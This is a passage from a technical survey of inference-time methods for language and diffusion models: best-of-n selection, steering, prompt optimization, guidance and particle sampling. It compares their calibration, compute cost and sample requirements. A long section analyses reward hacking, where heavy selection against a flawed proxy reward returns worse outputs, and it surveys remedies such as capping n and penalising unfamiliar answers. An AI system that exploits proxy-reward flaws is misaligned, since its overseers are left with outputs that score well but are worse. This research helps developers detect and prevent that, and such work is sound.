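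Steering the model from low to high confidence raised the share of questions it answered correctly by about 30 percentage points and the share it answered incorrectly by 29. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good. Steering had a much larger effect on how often the model answered than on how accurate its answers were.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and another quarter to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. These results are good evidence that confidence influences abstention, but lowering the abstention rate is different from improving calibration.

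### How best-of-n can worsen calibration

Best-of-n can increase overconfidence if the scorer prefers confident answers. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove this for a system that states a confidence r with each answer and an overseer who approves only answers above a confidence threshold. On a hard task, the model's true success rate p* is below the threshold, so every approved answer is overconfident. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

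- The base model's answers almost never have tied scores.
- The model sometimes states a confidence above the threshold.
- Among answers above the threshold, one with higher stated confidence never gets a lower score.

Under these assumptions, the average of (r − p*)² among approved answers is at least as large with best-of-n as with a single draw. It is strictly larger if n is at least 2 and stated confidence varies among approved answers.

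The proof uses the fact that best-of-n weights each answer by n u^(n−1), where u is the answer's score quantile. This weight rises with the score, so among approved answers it never falls as stated confidence rises. Above the threshold, the error (r − p*)² also grows with confidence. Best-of-n therefore gives the most weight to the approved answers with the largest errors.

For example, suppose stated confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the approval threshold is 0.7, the true success rate is 0.5, and the scorer ranks answers by stated confidence. Approved answers have an average confidence of 0.85 with a single draw and 0.94 with best-of-16. The average squared error rises from 0.13 to 0.20, and approaches 0.25 as the number of samples grows.

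Lovén and colleagues call this kind of scorer a noiseless verifier, meaning that it ranks answers perfectly by stated confidence, whether or not they are correct. The theorem therefore does not show that a perfect correctness checker would worsen calibration. It also compares every answer's stated confidence with the same success rate, so it does not account for a model's more confident answers being right more often.

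In their experiment, calibration depended heavily on the scorer. They drew 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 100 tasks, repeated this five times, and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence. One scorer used the correct answers to favor samples whose confidence matched the outcome. Best-of-32 with this scorer cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. Adding a large bonus for passing the approval threshold raised the score to about 0.39, 41 percent worse than without the bonus but still better than a single draw.

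Another scorer had no information about which answers were right and gave the same kind of bonus to confidence near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.7, its Brier score was 0.60, worse than that of a single draw. Above the threshold, this scorer always gives higher confidence a higher score, so it is closer to the case in the theorem.

Selection can also invalidate a calibration that was sound for single samples. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) studies verifiers that accept only answers scoring above a cutoff, which developers set on calibration data to limit errors. When the calibration data came from single samples but the deployed answers were selected by best-of-n, the error rate among accepted answers rose with n.

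Applying best-of-n to the calibration data as well restored the guarantee, but at n = 32 the system then accepted at most 0.5 percent of answers on average in three of the four main settings. This low acceptance rate is probably due in part to the small calibration sets, which contained 74 and 122 problems.

### Choosing answers by confidence

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Suppose a model generates ten answers to an easy question, nine of them correct, and assigns each one 90 percent confidence. It then generates ten answers to a hard question, one of them correct, and assigns each one 10 percent. Because all ten answers to each question have the same confidence, picking the most confident one is the same as picking at random.

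AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.9 for all 20 answers together but 0.5, the same as chance, within either question. Selection among a question's samples depends only on the within-question value. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with the same two values and recommends measuring the two separately.

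Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found this problem in real models. They trained a linear probe, a simple predictor, to estimate whether an answer would be correct, using the model's activations just before it answered. For Qwen3-14B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. But its AUROC within questions was only 0.65. Picking the candidate with the highest probe score gave about the same accuracy as majority voting, far below the share of questions with at least one correct candidate.

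SCATR, which also reads activations, did better at selecting answers in mathematics and coding. Mistakes in long solutions may show up more clearly in the activations than misremembered facts do.

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence of the candidates that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If four candidates give the right answer with confidence 0.8 and six give the same wrong answer with confidence 0.5, the right answer wins by 3.2 to 3.0, although it would lose a plain vote. If all ten have equal confidence, the weights make no difference. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) found that the more two answers to the same question differed in confidence, the better confidence indicated which was right.

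Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for right answers minus the squared error of its stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the model had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, with almost the same accuracy. Averaged over seven datasets, confidence-weighted voting beat plain voting, selection of the most confident answer, and two methods that used the likelihood of the text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also report that using confidence from a 4-billion-parameter model trained for calibration improved on majority voting.

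Both tests used models trained to state calibrated confidence, so they don't show that weighting by an ordinary model's stated confidence would help as much. Damani and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. If only one answer can be right, a model's average confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100 percent. Their model's totals were close to 100 percent on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar types of questions.

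## Compute cost

Best-of-16 sampling runs the model 16 times per request, while an optimized prompt needs only one run per request, after an initial search that may have run the model thousands of times. To compare the methods, we count the compute for one ordinary output from the base model as 1.

### One-off and per-request costs

| Method | One-off cost | Compute per request | Waiting time | Access |
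|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Example texts, tuning runs | About 1 | About 1 | Activations |
| Optimized prompt | Often thousands of scored runs | About 1 | About 1 | Text only |
| Classifier-free guidance | None after ordinary training | 2 | 1 to 2 | Logits or scores at every step |
| Reward-gradient guidance | None, or training a value model | 1 plus forward and backward passes at each step | Same as compute | Gradients at every step |
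| Best-of-n | A scorer | n, plus n scorings | Slowest candidate, if all run at once | Finished outputs |
| Particle sampling | None, or a scorer | Number of particles | Often 1 to 3 | Partial outputs |
| Markov chain | None, or a scorer | Grows with length | Same as compute | Regeneration from any point |

Activation steering adds almost no compute per token. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes a few thousand more. Finding a good vector takes much more compute. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiments, the search required at least 4,000 answers for each model and behavior.

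An optimized prompt is usually longer than the original, but the model processes its input in parallel and can reuse stored results for text that never changes. The new prompt can also reduce the compute a request takes. For example, GEPA's prompt for MATH-500 cut output tokens by about a third.

Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step, although both runs fit in one batch. Reward guidance also needs the gradient of the reward, which requires a backward pass through the reward model and often through the generator. Averaging over k possible completions multiplies the generation and scoring work by k. The damping schedule that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose needs no extra network runs.

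Of the simple methods, best-of-n uses the most compute per request, but its candidates are independent and can be generated in parallel. This saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity. On a server that is already full, 15 extra candidates displace 15 other users' requests.

Drawing candidates one at a time uses less compute than drawing them in parallel but takes longer. Suppose each draw is right with probability 0.3 and a perfect checker stops the process at the first right answer, with a limit of eight draws. The system succeeds 94 percent of the time, the same as with eight parallel draws, but uses 3.1 draws on average. In the worst case, the user waits eight times as long as for one answer.

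### When a one-off search pays for itself

Let F be the one-off cost of a shifting method and g its cost per request. Best-of-n costs n(1 + s) per request, where s is the cost of scoring one candidate. After R requests, the totals are F + gR and n(1 + s)R. They are equal when

R = F / [n(1 + s) − g].

If the denominator is zero or negative, the one-off cost never pays for itself.

GEPA used 3,936 rollouts on average in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. If each rollout costs as much as one request, scoring is free and the new prompt doesn't change the cost of an answer, the break-even points are:

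| Alternative | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 3,936 |
| Best-of-4 | 1,312 |
| Best-of-16 | 263 |
| Best-of-64 | 63 |

A busy service reaches these numbers within minutes, so a prompt search adds little compute per request for any task that recurs often. For someone with only fifty problems to solve, best-of-n uses less compute, even at n = 64. The calculation leaves out the compute used by the model that rewrites the prompts, and a developer has to repeat the search when the task or the model changes.

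The formula also applies only when both methods reach the same quality. If an optimized prompt raises accuracy to 60 percent and best-of-16 raises it to 75 percent, the prompt can't reach 75 percent with less compute, however many requests it serves.

### How many draws selection needs

A selection method cannot return an output that it never draws. If each draw has a 0.001 probability of being good, the chance that n independent draws include no good output is 0.999^n, which falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995. When the probability p of a good output is small, a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one takes about 3/p draws, so a one-in-a-million output takes about three million draws. A prompt that raises p from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the number of draws from about 3,000 to about 300.

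Approximating an entire target distribution can be harder than finding one good output. Importance sampling draws from the base distribution and weights each output by how many times likelier the target makes it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimates need about

exp(KL(target‖base))

draws, and that far fewer will not do. Call the KL divergence L. A typical output of the target has a log weight near L, which means that the base makes it about e^L times less likely than the target does. The base sampler therefore reaches the region where the target has most of its probability only about once in e^L draws. With many fewer draws, the sample usually contains only outputs with tiny weights, so their average falls well short of its true value of 1.

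A coin-flip example shows how quickly the number of samples needed for selection grows. Suppose the base model flips a fair coin and the target distribution has 60 percent heads. The divergence L is then 0.0201 nats per flip, so the number of samples needed, roughly e^L, is about 7.5 for 100 flips and 560 million for 1,000 flips. Random variation in the weights makes the second figure uncertain by a factor of several hundred in either direction. A shifting method could sample from the target exactly in a single run by raising the probability of heads to 60 percent at every flip.

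Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee high accuracy. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, derives an error bound inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws. The true error may fall faster, since Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their bounds tight.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study a problem closer to best-of-n. They ask how many base samples a method needs to pick one whose distribution is within ε of the target in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If only an upper bound D on the KL divergence is known, about exp(D/ε) samples are enough, up to constants in the exponent, and some targets need nearly that many.

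The number of draws needed can be far more than exp(D), because D is an average and can be low even when the target makes a few rare outputs much more likely. Suppose the target gives 10 percent of its probability to a group of outputs to which the base gives only 0.00045 percent. The KL divergence D can then be as low as 0.9, so exp(D) is about 2.5. But selecting among n draws can make an output at most n times as likely, so raising this group to 10 percent takes at least 22,000 draws. Getting within 0.05 of the target still takes about 11,000.

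If no output is more than M times as likely under the target as under the base, classical rejection sampling needs M draws on average for each output it accepts. It accepts each draw with probability w/M, where w is the draw's probability under the target divided by its probability under the base. The accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly.

These limits apply to methods that choose among complete, independent outputs. Markov chain and particle methods can do better by correcting an output in stages. In the coin example, a sampler could build the 1,000 flips in ten blocks of 100, choosing among about 55 versions of each block to allow for random variation. This takes as much work as generating 55 complete strings, instead of hundreds of millions. It works because each flip's effect on the weight is known immediately. If the reward depends on something that appears only at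 the end, there is no information to guide the early choices.

### Rewards that are hard to tilt toward

Shifting avoids the need for many draws if we know how to change each sampling step. This is easy for some rewards. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that a diffusion model can sample from the tilted distribution for any linear reward b·x without extra network runs. At noise level σ, with a = √(1 − σ²), the sampler evaluates the model's score at x + (σ²/a)b instead of at x, then adds b/a. If the model's scores are exact, this gives the exact score of the noised target, and the remaining error comes from taking finitely many steps.

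Quadratic rewards can be much harder. Moitra and colleagues prove this using the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 5, 8 can, because 3 + 5 = 8. The problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to solve every large case efficiently.

The proof turns the puzzle into a sampling task:

1. Let the base distribution choose a plus or minus sign for each of d numbers at random. Its scores are easy to compute.
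2. Let the reward be −(d + 5) times the square of the signed sum.
3. A correct split has a signed sum of zero, so its weight under the tilt is 1. Any other choice of signs has a sum of at least 1 in size, so its weight is at most e^−(d+5).
4. There are only 2^d choices of signs, so if a correct split exists, the tilted distribution gives all the wrong ones together less than half a percent of its probability.

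An efficient sampler for the tilted distribution would therefore find a correct split almost every time one exists. The problem is difficult even though the reward depends on only one direction in the space of outputs. Dandapanthula and Boffi's quadratic example has an exact solution because its base distribution is a single Gaussian, whereas this base has 2^d separate modes.

The theorem covers every algorithm that works from the model's scores, so it also applies to selection. Best-of-n would have to draw a correct split by chance from 2^d equally likely choices. However, the theorem is a worst-case result, and its rewards can have exponentially large coefficients. An efficient method might still exist for moderate coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues think this unlikely.

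*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) gives an efficient sampler for convex rewards that depend on only a few directions, although its running time grows exponentially with the number of directions. The paper also shows that the difficulty depends on how one measures distance from the base model. KL divergence leads to reweighting outputs, while Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, leads to moving each base sample to a nearby point with a better reward. This second task is tractable for concave rewards, including the hard quadratic kind.

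The two targets can differ considerably. For example, if the base model's outputs form two equal clusters centered at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)², tilting cuts the left cluster's share from 50 to about 11 percent. The Wasserstein version in the paper keeps that cluster's share at 50 percent but moves its center from −2 to 0, where the base model rarely produces samples. A developer who wants outputs that are likely under the base model would probably prefer the tilt.

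### Measured costs of power sampling

The cost of power sampling depends heavily on how it is implemented. Suppose Karan and Du's Markov chain builds an answer in K blocks, with M revisions after each. A revision regenerates half of the text so far on average. Azizi and colleagues add this up and get an expected cost of

1 + M(K + 1)/4

times that of an ordinary answer. The cost per token grows with the answer's length, so the total for a long answer grows with its square. Even if every revision changed only the latest block, ten revisions per block would cost six times as much as ordinary sampling.

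The chain's developers estimated that it takes 8.8 times as much compute as ordinary sampling on MATH500, according to Ji and colleagues. Azizi and colleagues measured waiting times 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling's on the same benchmark, depending on the model. Block length may explain much of the difference. For a 679-token answer, the formula's main term, MK/4, is 8.8 with the original 192-token blocks but 27 with the 64-token blocks that Azizi and colleagues use in their calculation.

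Ji and colleagues report a speed-up of over 10 times for their look-ahead method, and Azizi and colleagues report up to 17.6 times for their particle sampler.

| Setting | Markov chain | Faster method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 2.5 min | 0.22 min | 11 |
| Ji, DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 0.63 min | 0.25 min | 2.5 |
| Ji, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.1 min | 0.36 min | 11 |
| Azizi, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 28.3× ordinary | 1.61× | 17.6 |
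| Azizi, Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 16.1× ordinary | 3.14× | 5.1 |
| Azizi, Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 30.6× ordinary | 0.76× | 40 |

The particle sampler runs its particles as one batch, which saves time but not necessarily compute. Its 64 particles use as much compute as generating 64 answers. According to the formula with 64-token blocks, the chain uses about 30 times the compute of a single answer when answers are 679 tokens long, and about 83 times when they are 2,048 tokens long. The particle sampler needed little extra memory, peaking at 18.4 GB on MATH500 compared with 15.5 GB for a single answer, because particles with a common ancestor share stored results until they diverge.

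In all six of Azizi and colleagues' comparisons, the particle sampler with 64 particles beat best-of-64, which chose the answer with the highest log-probability, by 1 to 12 percentage points. But on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues' majority vote over only 16 samples scored about 3 points higher than the 64-particle sampler. When answers can be matched with one another, a vote can be more accurate and use less compute.

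### Image generation at equal budget

Best-of-n finishes every image, including those that look poor halfway through. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) instead start with eight images, keep the best four after a quarter of the denoising steps, and finish only the best two after half. This takes as much denoising as 8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 full runs, the same as best-of-4. At each cut, the reward model ImageReward scores a prediction of each finished image.

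The comparison of pruning with other methods used a budget of four runs. GenEval uses object detectors to check whether images match their prompts. The human score is the percentage of images that at least two of three raters judged to match.

| | SD 1.5, GenEval | SD 1.5, human | SDXL, GenEval | SDXL, human | SD 3.5, GenEval | SD 3.5, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.434 | 43.1 | 0.529 | 53.1 | 0.713 | 78.7 |
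| Best-of-4 | 0.542 | 59.4 | 0.629 | 68.2 | 0.747 | 83.1 |
| Particle resampling | 0.531 | 56.9 | 0.627 | 67.6 | 0.742 | 83.7 |
| Tree search | 0.506 | 51.4 | 0.589 | 64.9 | 0.704 | 82.4 |
| Pruning | 0.574 | 62.4 | 0.645 | 71.3 | 0.747 | 84.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from generating four images instead of one. Pruning scores 1 to 3 points higher than best-of-4 in the human ratings. With 553 images per method, each of these differences could be due to chance, but pruning had the highest human score on all three models. Particle resampling did no better than best-of-4 on most measures. It needs randomness during denoising so that copies of an image can diverge, but too much randomness harms image quality in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

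Decoding and scoring the unfinished images made pruning 5 to 13 percent slower than best-of-4, though still much faster than best-of-8. On SDXL, it took 13.7 seconds, compared with 12.5 for best-of-4 and 23.9 for best-of-8. Peak memory on that model rose from 8.3 to 13.3 GiB. Pruning suits prompt matching because an image's layout settles early. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for fine detail, which appears late.

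They also tested versions of two of the models that had been fine-tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning takes compute once and adds none to later requests. A single image from the fine-tuned SDXL scored 0.581 on GenEval, below the 0.645 that pruning reached with the original model, so fine-tuning alone did not match pruning here, however many requests its compute is spread over. Combining fine-tuning with pruning gave 0.667.

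Their comparison leaves out gradient guidance, which Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) test in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They train a critic, which is a value model built from a copy of the image generator, and use its gradient to guide each denoising step. The tests used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium that reinforcement learning had already improved, and the score was HPSv2.1, a learned measure of human preference. From best to worst, the main results were:

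- **Stable Diffusion 1.5:** guidance with best-of-n, guidance alone, best-of-n.
- **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:** guidance with best-of-n, best-of-n, guidance alone, particle resampling.

Liang and colleagues describe the sampling budget as the same for all methods, but guidance alone makes one image per prompt while best-of-n makes n. A guided image also takes more compute than an ordinary one, because each step adds a forward pass through the critic, which is about as large as the generator, and a backward pass to the noisy image. If each of these passes takes about as much compute as one generator run, a guided image takes about as much as three ordinary images. Guidance alone is then comparable to best-of-3, and guidance with best-of-n uses about three times the compute of best-of-n. The combination ranked first, which shows that the two methods complement each other, but not that combining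 them is the best use of a fixed budget.

Training the critic also takes a large amount of compute, though only once. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training ran for 300 iterations of 3,840 images, or about 1.15 million images, on eight H100 GPUs. Counting only the compute used to generate those images, guidance would use less total compute than best-of-4 after about 1.15 million requests, and less than best-of-16 after about 89,000. But the same training run also improved the generator, so a developer who wanted that improvement anyway would get the critic with little extra compute.

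## Reward hacking under each method

Khalaf and colleagues use the winner's curse to explain reward hacking in best-of-n. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated that value and so tends to overpay. Similarly, the candidate with the highest proxy reward often ranks first partly because its proxy reward is too high, and a larger pool of candidates contains larger errors.

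Overestimation alone doesn't make the returned outputs worse. Suppose true rewards and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.50, made up of 1.25 in true reward and 1.25 in error. With 1,000 candidates, both averages rise to 2.29, so quality improves even as the overestimate grows. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse on average than those that score slightly lower.

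To put this precisely, let Q(u) be the average true reward of base outputs whose score is at quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n u^(n−1), so the average true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

For example, suppose Q(u) = u − u^100. True reward then rises with the score until the top few percent, where it falls to zero. The integral is n/(n+1) − n/(n+100), which is 0.49 for one draw, 0.82 for 10, 0.49 for 100, and 0.09 for 1,000.

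### How often the true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that allows V(n) to have only four shapes:

- **Steady improvement:** the true reward rises with n.
- **Reward hacking:** it rises up to some n, the hacking threshold, and then falls.
- **Reward grokking:** it falls at first and then rises.
- **Immediate decline:** it falls from the start.

The true reward therefore has at most one turning point. The theorem doesn't show that reward hacking has to happen, even though its title calls hacking inevitable. Steady improvement is one of the four shapes.

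The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward, and V(n) can turn twice if quality rises, falls and rises again along the score scale. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50 percent of base outputs are wrong, the next 30 percent right, the next 19 percent wrong and the top 1 percent right. Best-of-n is then right 31 percent of the time with one draw, 42 percent with three, 18 percent with 15 and 47 percent with 64. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that V(n) never has more turning points than Q, which covers this example. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first n where the true reward drops.

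Finding this n requires some measurements of true reward. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and solves for the n at which V(n) stops rising. For soft best-of-n, it holds n fixed and looks for the λ at which true reward and proxy quantile are uncorrelated among the returned outputs. An expensive judge can supply the true rewards because calibration happens only once.

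Their first experiment used a proxy reward with an artificial flaw to score 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, generated with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. For most responses the true reward equaled the proxy, but among the top scorers it fell as the proxy rose. As n grew, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell, as expected. When the flaw was limited to the top 5 percent of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates.

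In a more realistic test, AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true rewards. The proxies were much smaller models trained on its preferences, in some runs with 25 percent label noise. Some proxies also produced the rise and fall, and tuning n or λ avoided the decline. AlpacaRM is imperfect, so this experiment measures disagreement between two models rather than between a model and people.

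### How large the loss can be

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) bounds the loss in terms of two quantities. The first, ε², is the average squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over the base model's outputs. The second, the coverage coefficient C, is how many times likelier an output is under a comparison distribution of good outputs than under the base model, averaged over outputs drawn from the comparison distribution. A high C means poor coverage. For example, if good outputs have 1/64 of the base model's probability and the comparison distribution is the base model restricted to them, C is 64.

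Regret is the comparison distribution's average true reward minus the method's. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √(n ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains nothing good. The second comes from the fact that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as the base does. The average squared error among winners is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

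With C = 64 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are:

| Candidates | C/n | √(n ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the proxy is wrong about only one output, which the base model produces once per million samples and the proxy rates 1 instead of 0, then ε is 0.001. Best-of-1,600 would return that output at most 0.16 percent of the time, so the bound of 0.04 is pessimistic for this error. But Huang and colleagues construct other cases in which regret grows as √(n ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

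They also show that best-of-n is not optimal. With the ideal n, its regret is on the order of (Cε²)^(1/3), or 0.04 here. A more cautious sampler can reach about √(Cε²), or 0.008, which is the lowest regret any method can guarantee.

### A pessimistic sampler and its price

Huang and colleagues replace the exponential weights of the tilted distribution with weights that rise in a straight line. An output with proxy reward r gets the weight

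w = max(0, (r − τ)/β),

where β controls the caution and τ is a threshold. The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates from the base model and score them.
2. Find the τ that makes their average weight 1.
3. Go through another n draws one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one more base sample if there is none.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the target distribution makes no output more than 21 times as likely as the base does. An exponential tilt of the same nominal strength, λ = 20, can make a rare output almost 500 million times as likely. A very rare output that mistakenly gets the top score therefore stays rare under the target distribution, but can become common under the exponential tilt.

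With the ideal β, regret falls to about √(Cε²). For any fixed β, increasing n doesn't weaken the guarantee. However, the method needs a larger pool, about √C/ε draws instead of (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 8,000 instead of 1,600 in the example. Developers also have to tune β, since its ideal value depends on C and ε, which they usually don't know.

The measured benefits of the pessimistic sampler are modest. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-n on Phi-3-Mini, using 8,192 draws, four reward models and three benchmarks. With its best β, the pessimistic sampler did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with OASST, the smallest reward model. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the pessimistic sampler raised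 it by 0.9 percent.

Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong tasks make best-of-n look better than it is. If all correct answers are equally good, the ideal distribution favors none of them over the others, and their theory then predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. Tasks graded on proof quality as well as correctness might show a larger difference.

Faria and Smith's QAlign also separates compute from optimization strength, by keeping λ fixed while the chain runs longer.

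### Which scoring errors do harm

The average size of a proxy's errors is a poor guide to what happens at the highest scores. Gui and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals the true reward plus an independent random error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given proxy score is right, for three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1.

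| Proxy score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 53% |

To get the same score as a right answer, a wrong answer needs an error one point larger. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. Under a Laplace distribution, the extra point always reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so beyond some point a higher score adds no information. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student-t, an error of 30 is almost as likely as one of 29, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

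Best-of-n therefore keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the base model's average with heavy-tailed errors. The return can be slow. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced clear declines, but errors with 30 degrees of freedom did not, although theory predicts they eventually would.

Gaussian errors in the proxy score are safe only if they don't depend on output quality. If the scores of bad outputs vary more than those of good ones, the highest scores come mainly from bad outputs, and best-of-n can do worse than a random draw. In one simulated failure of this kind, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. A proxy can therefore do well on a standard reward-model benchmark and still fail under heavy selection.

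How many candidates it takes for a scoring flaw to matter depends on where in the score range the flaw occurs. If scores are unreliable for the top-scoring 0.1 percent of outputs, best-of-16 returns one of those outputs only 1.6 percent of the time, while best-of-1,000 does so 63 percent of the time. A test with 16 candidates would almost certainly miss the problem.

### How often selection fails on real candidates

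Gui and colleagues then looked for failures in public data. The data contained 32 answers to each prompt from four language models on five tasks, scored by 13 reward models, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. The top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks.

Only one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed the rise and fall. Accuracy on MBPP+ with this model peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start. By 32 candidates, it had dropped 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B, and 7.6 even with the much larger Nemotron-340B.

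These results limit the claim that hacking is inevitable. For most of these reward models and tasks, it poses little risk to a developer who uses best-of-32. But tests with 32 candidates can't reveal flaws that matter only with hundreds or thousands. Huang and colleagues observed the decline on GSM8K using a reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates.

A second test used 256 answers per mathematics problem. When the four reward models saw both the question and the answer, as usual, accuracy did not clearly decline on either of two benchmarks. When one of them, Tulu 3 8B, saw only the answers on the harder benchmark, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points. There was no clear decline when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the unfamiliar format may have caused much of the drop.

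A simple remedy is to cap n wherever labeled data shows a problem. Gui and colleagues chose the caps using one half of the data and tested them on the other. The caps raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points on average across all 65. A softer selection rule did about as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of top-score quality at predicting where a cap would help, so a developer may not need a special diagnostic to find the riskiest cases.

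### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A cap applies equally to all high scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They also criticize Huang and colleagues' sampler as too conservative in practice, because it limits movement toward all unlikely answers, even those the reward model is unlikely to score wrongly.

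Their method, caution, trains a small predictor network on ordinary answers from the base model. The predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer. It does this well for familiar kinds of answers and poorly for strange ones, so its error can serve as a warning. The selection score is

proxy reward − λ × prediction error,

with both quantities rescaled to have the same spread. Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Computing the error costs about as much as scoring the answer with the reward model.

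Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, training the predictor only on GSM8K. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them not mathematical. The table gives each method's best accuracy at any n, then its accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
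| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The combined score nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently so poor there that using its score made the choices worse. A developer would need labeled examples to know this in advance.

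Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example with 1,000 candidates, the reward model gave first place to a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Because the penalty favors typical answers, it could also reject a correct solution that takes an unusual approach.

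Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but led to slightly worse selection, probably because they were also accurate on strange answers. Predicting the outputs of a randomly initialized network, a standard technique for detecting novelty, helped much less than predicting the reward model's activations. With the strongest combined penalty tested, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9 percent using the random network's outputs and 81.0 percent using the reward model's activations.

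### Best-of-n in robot control

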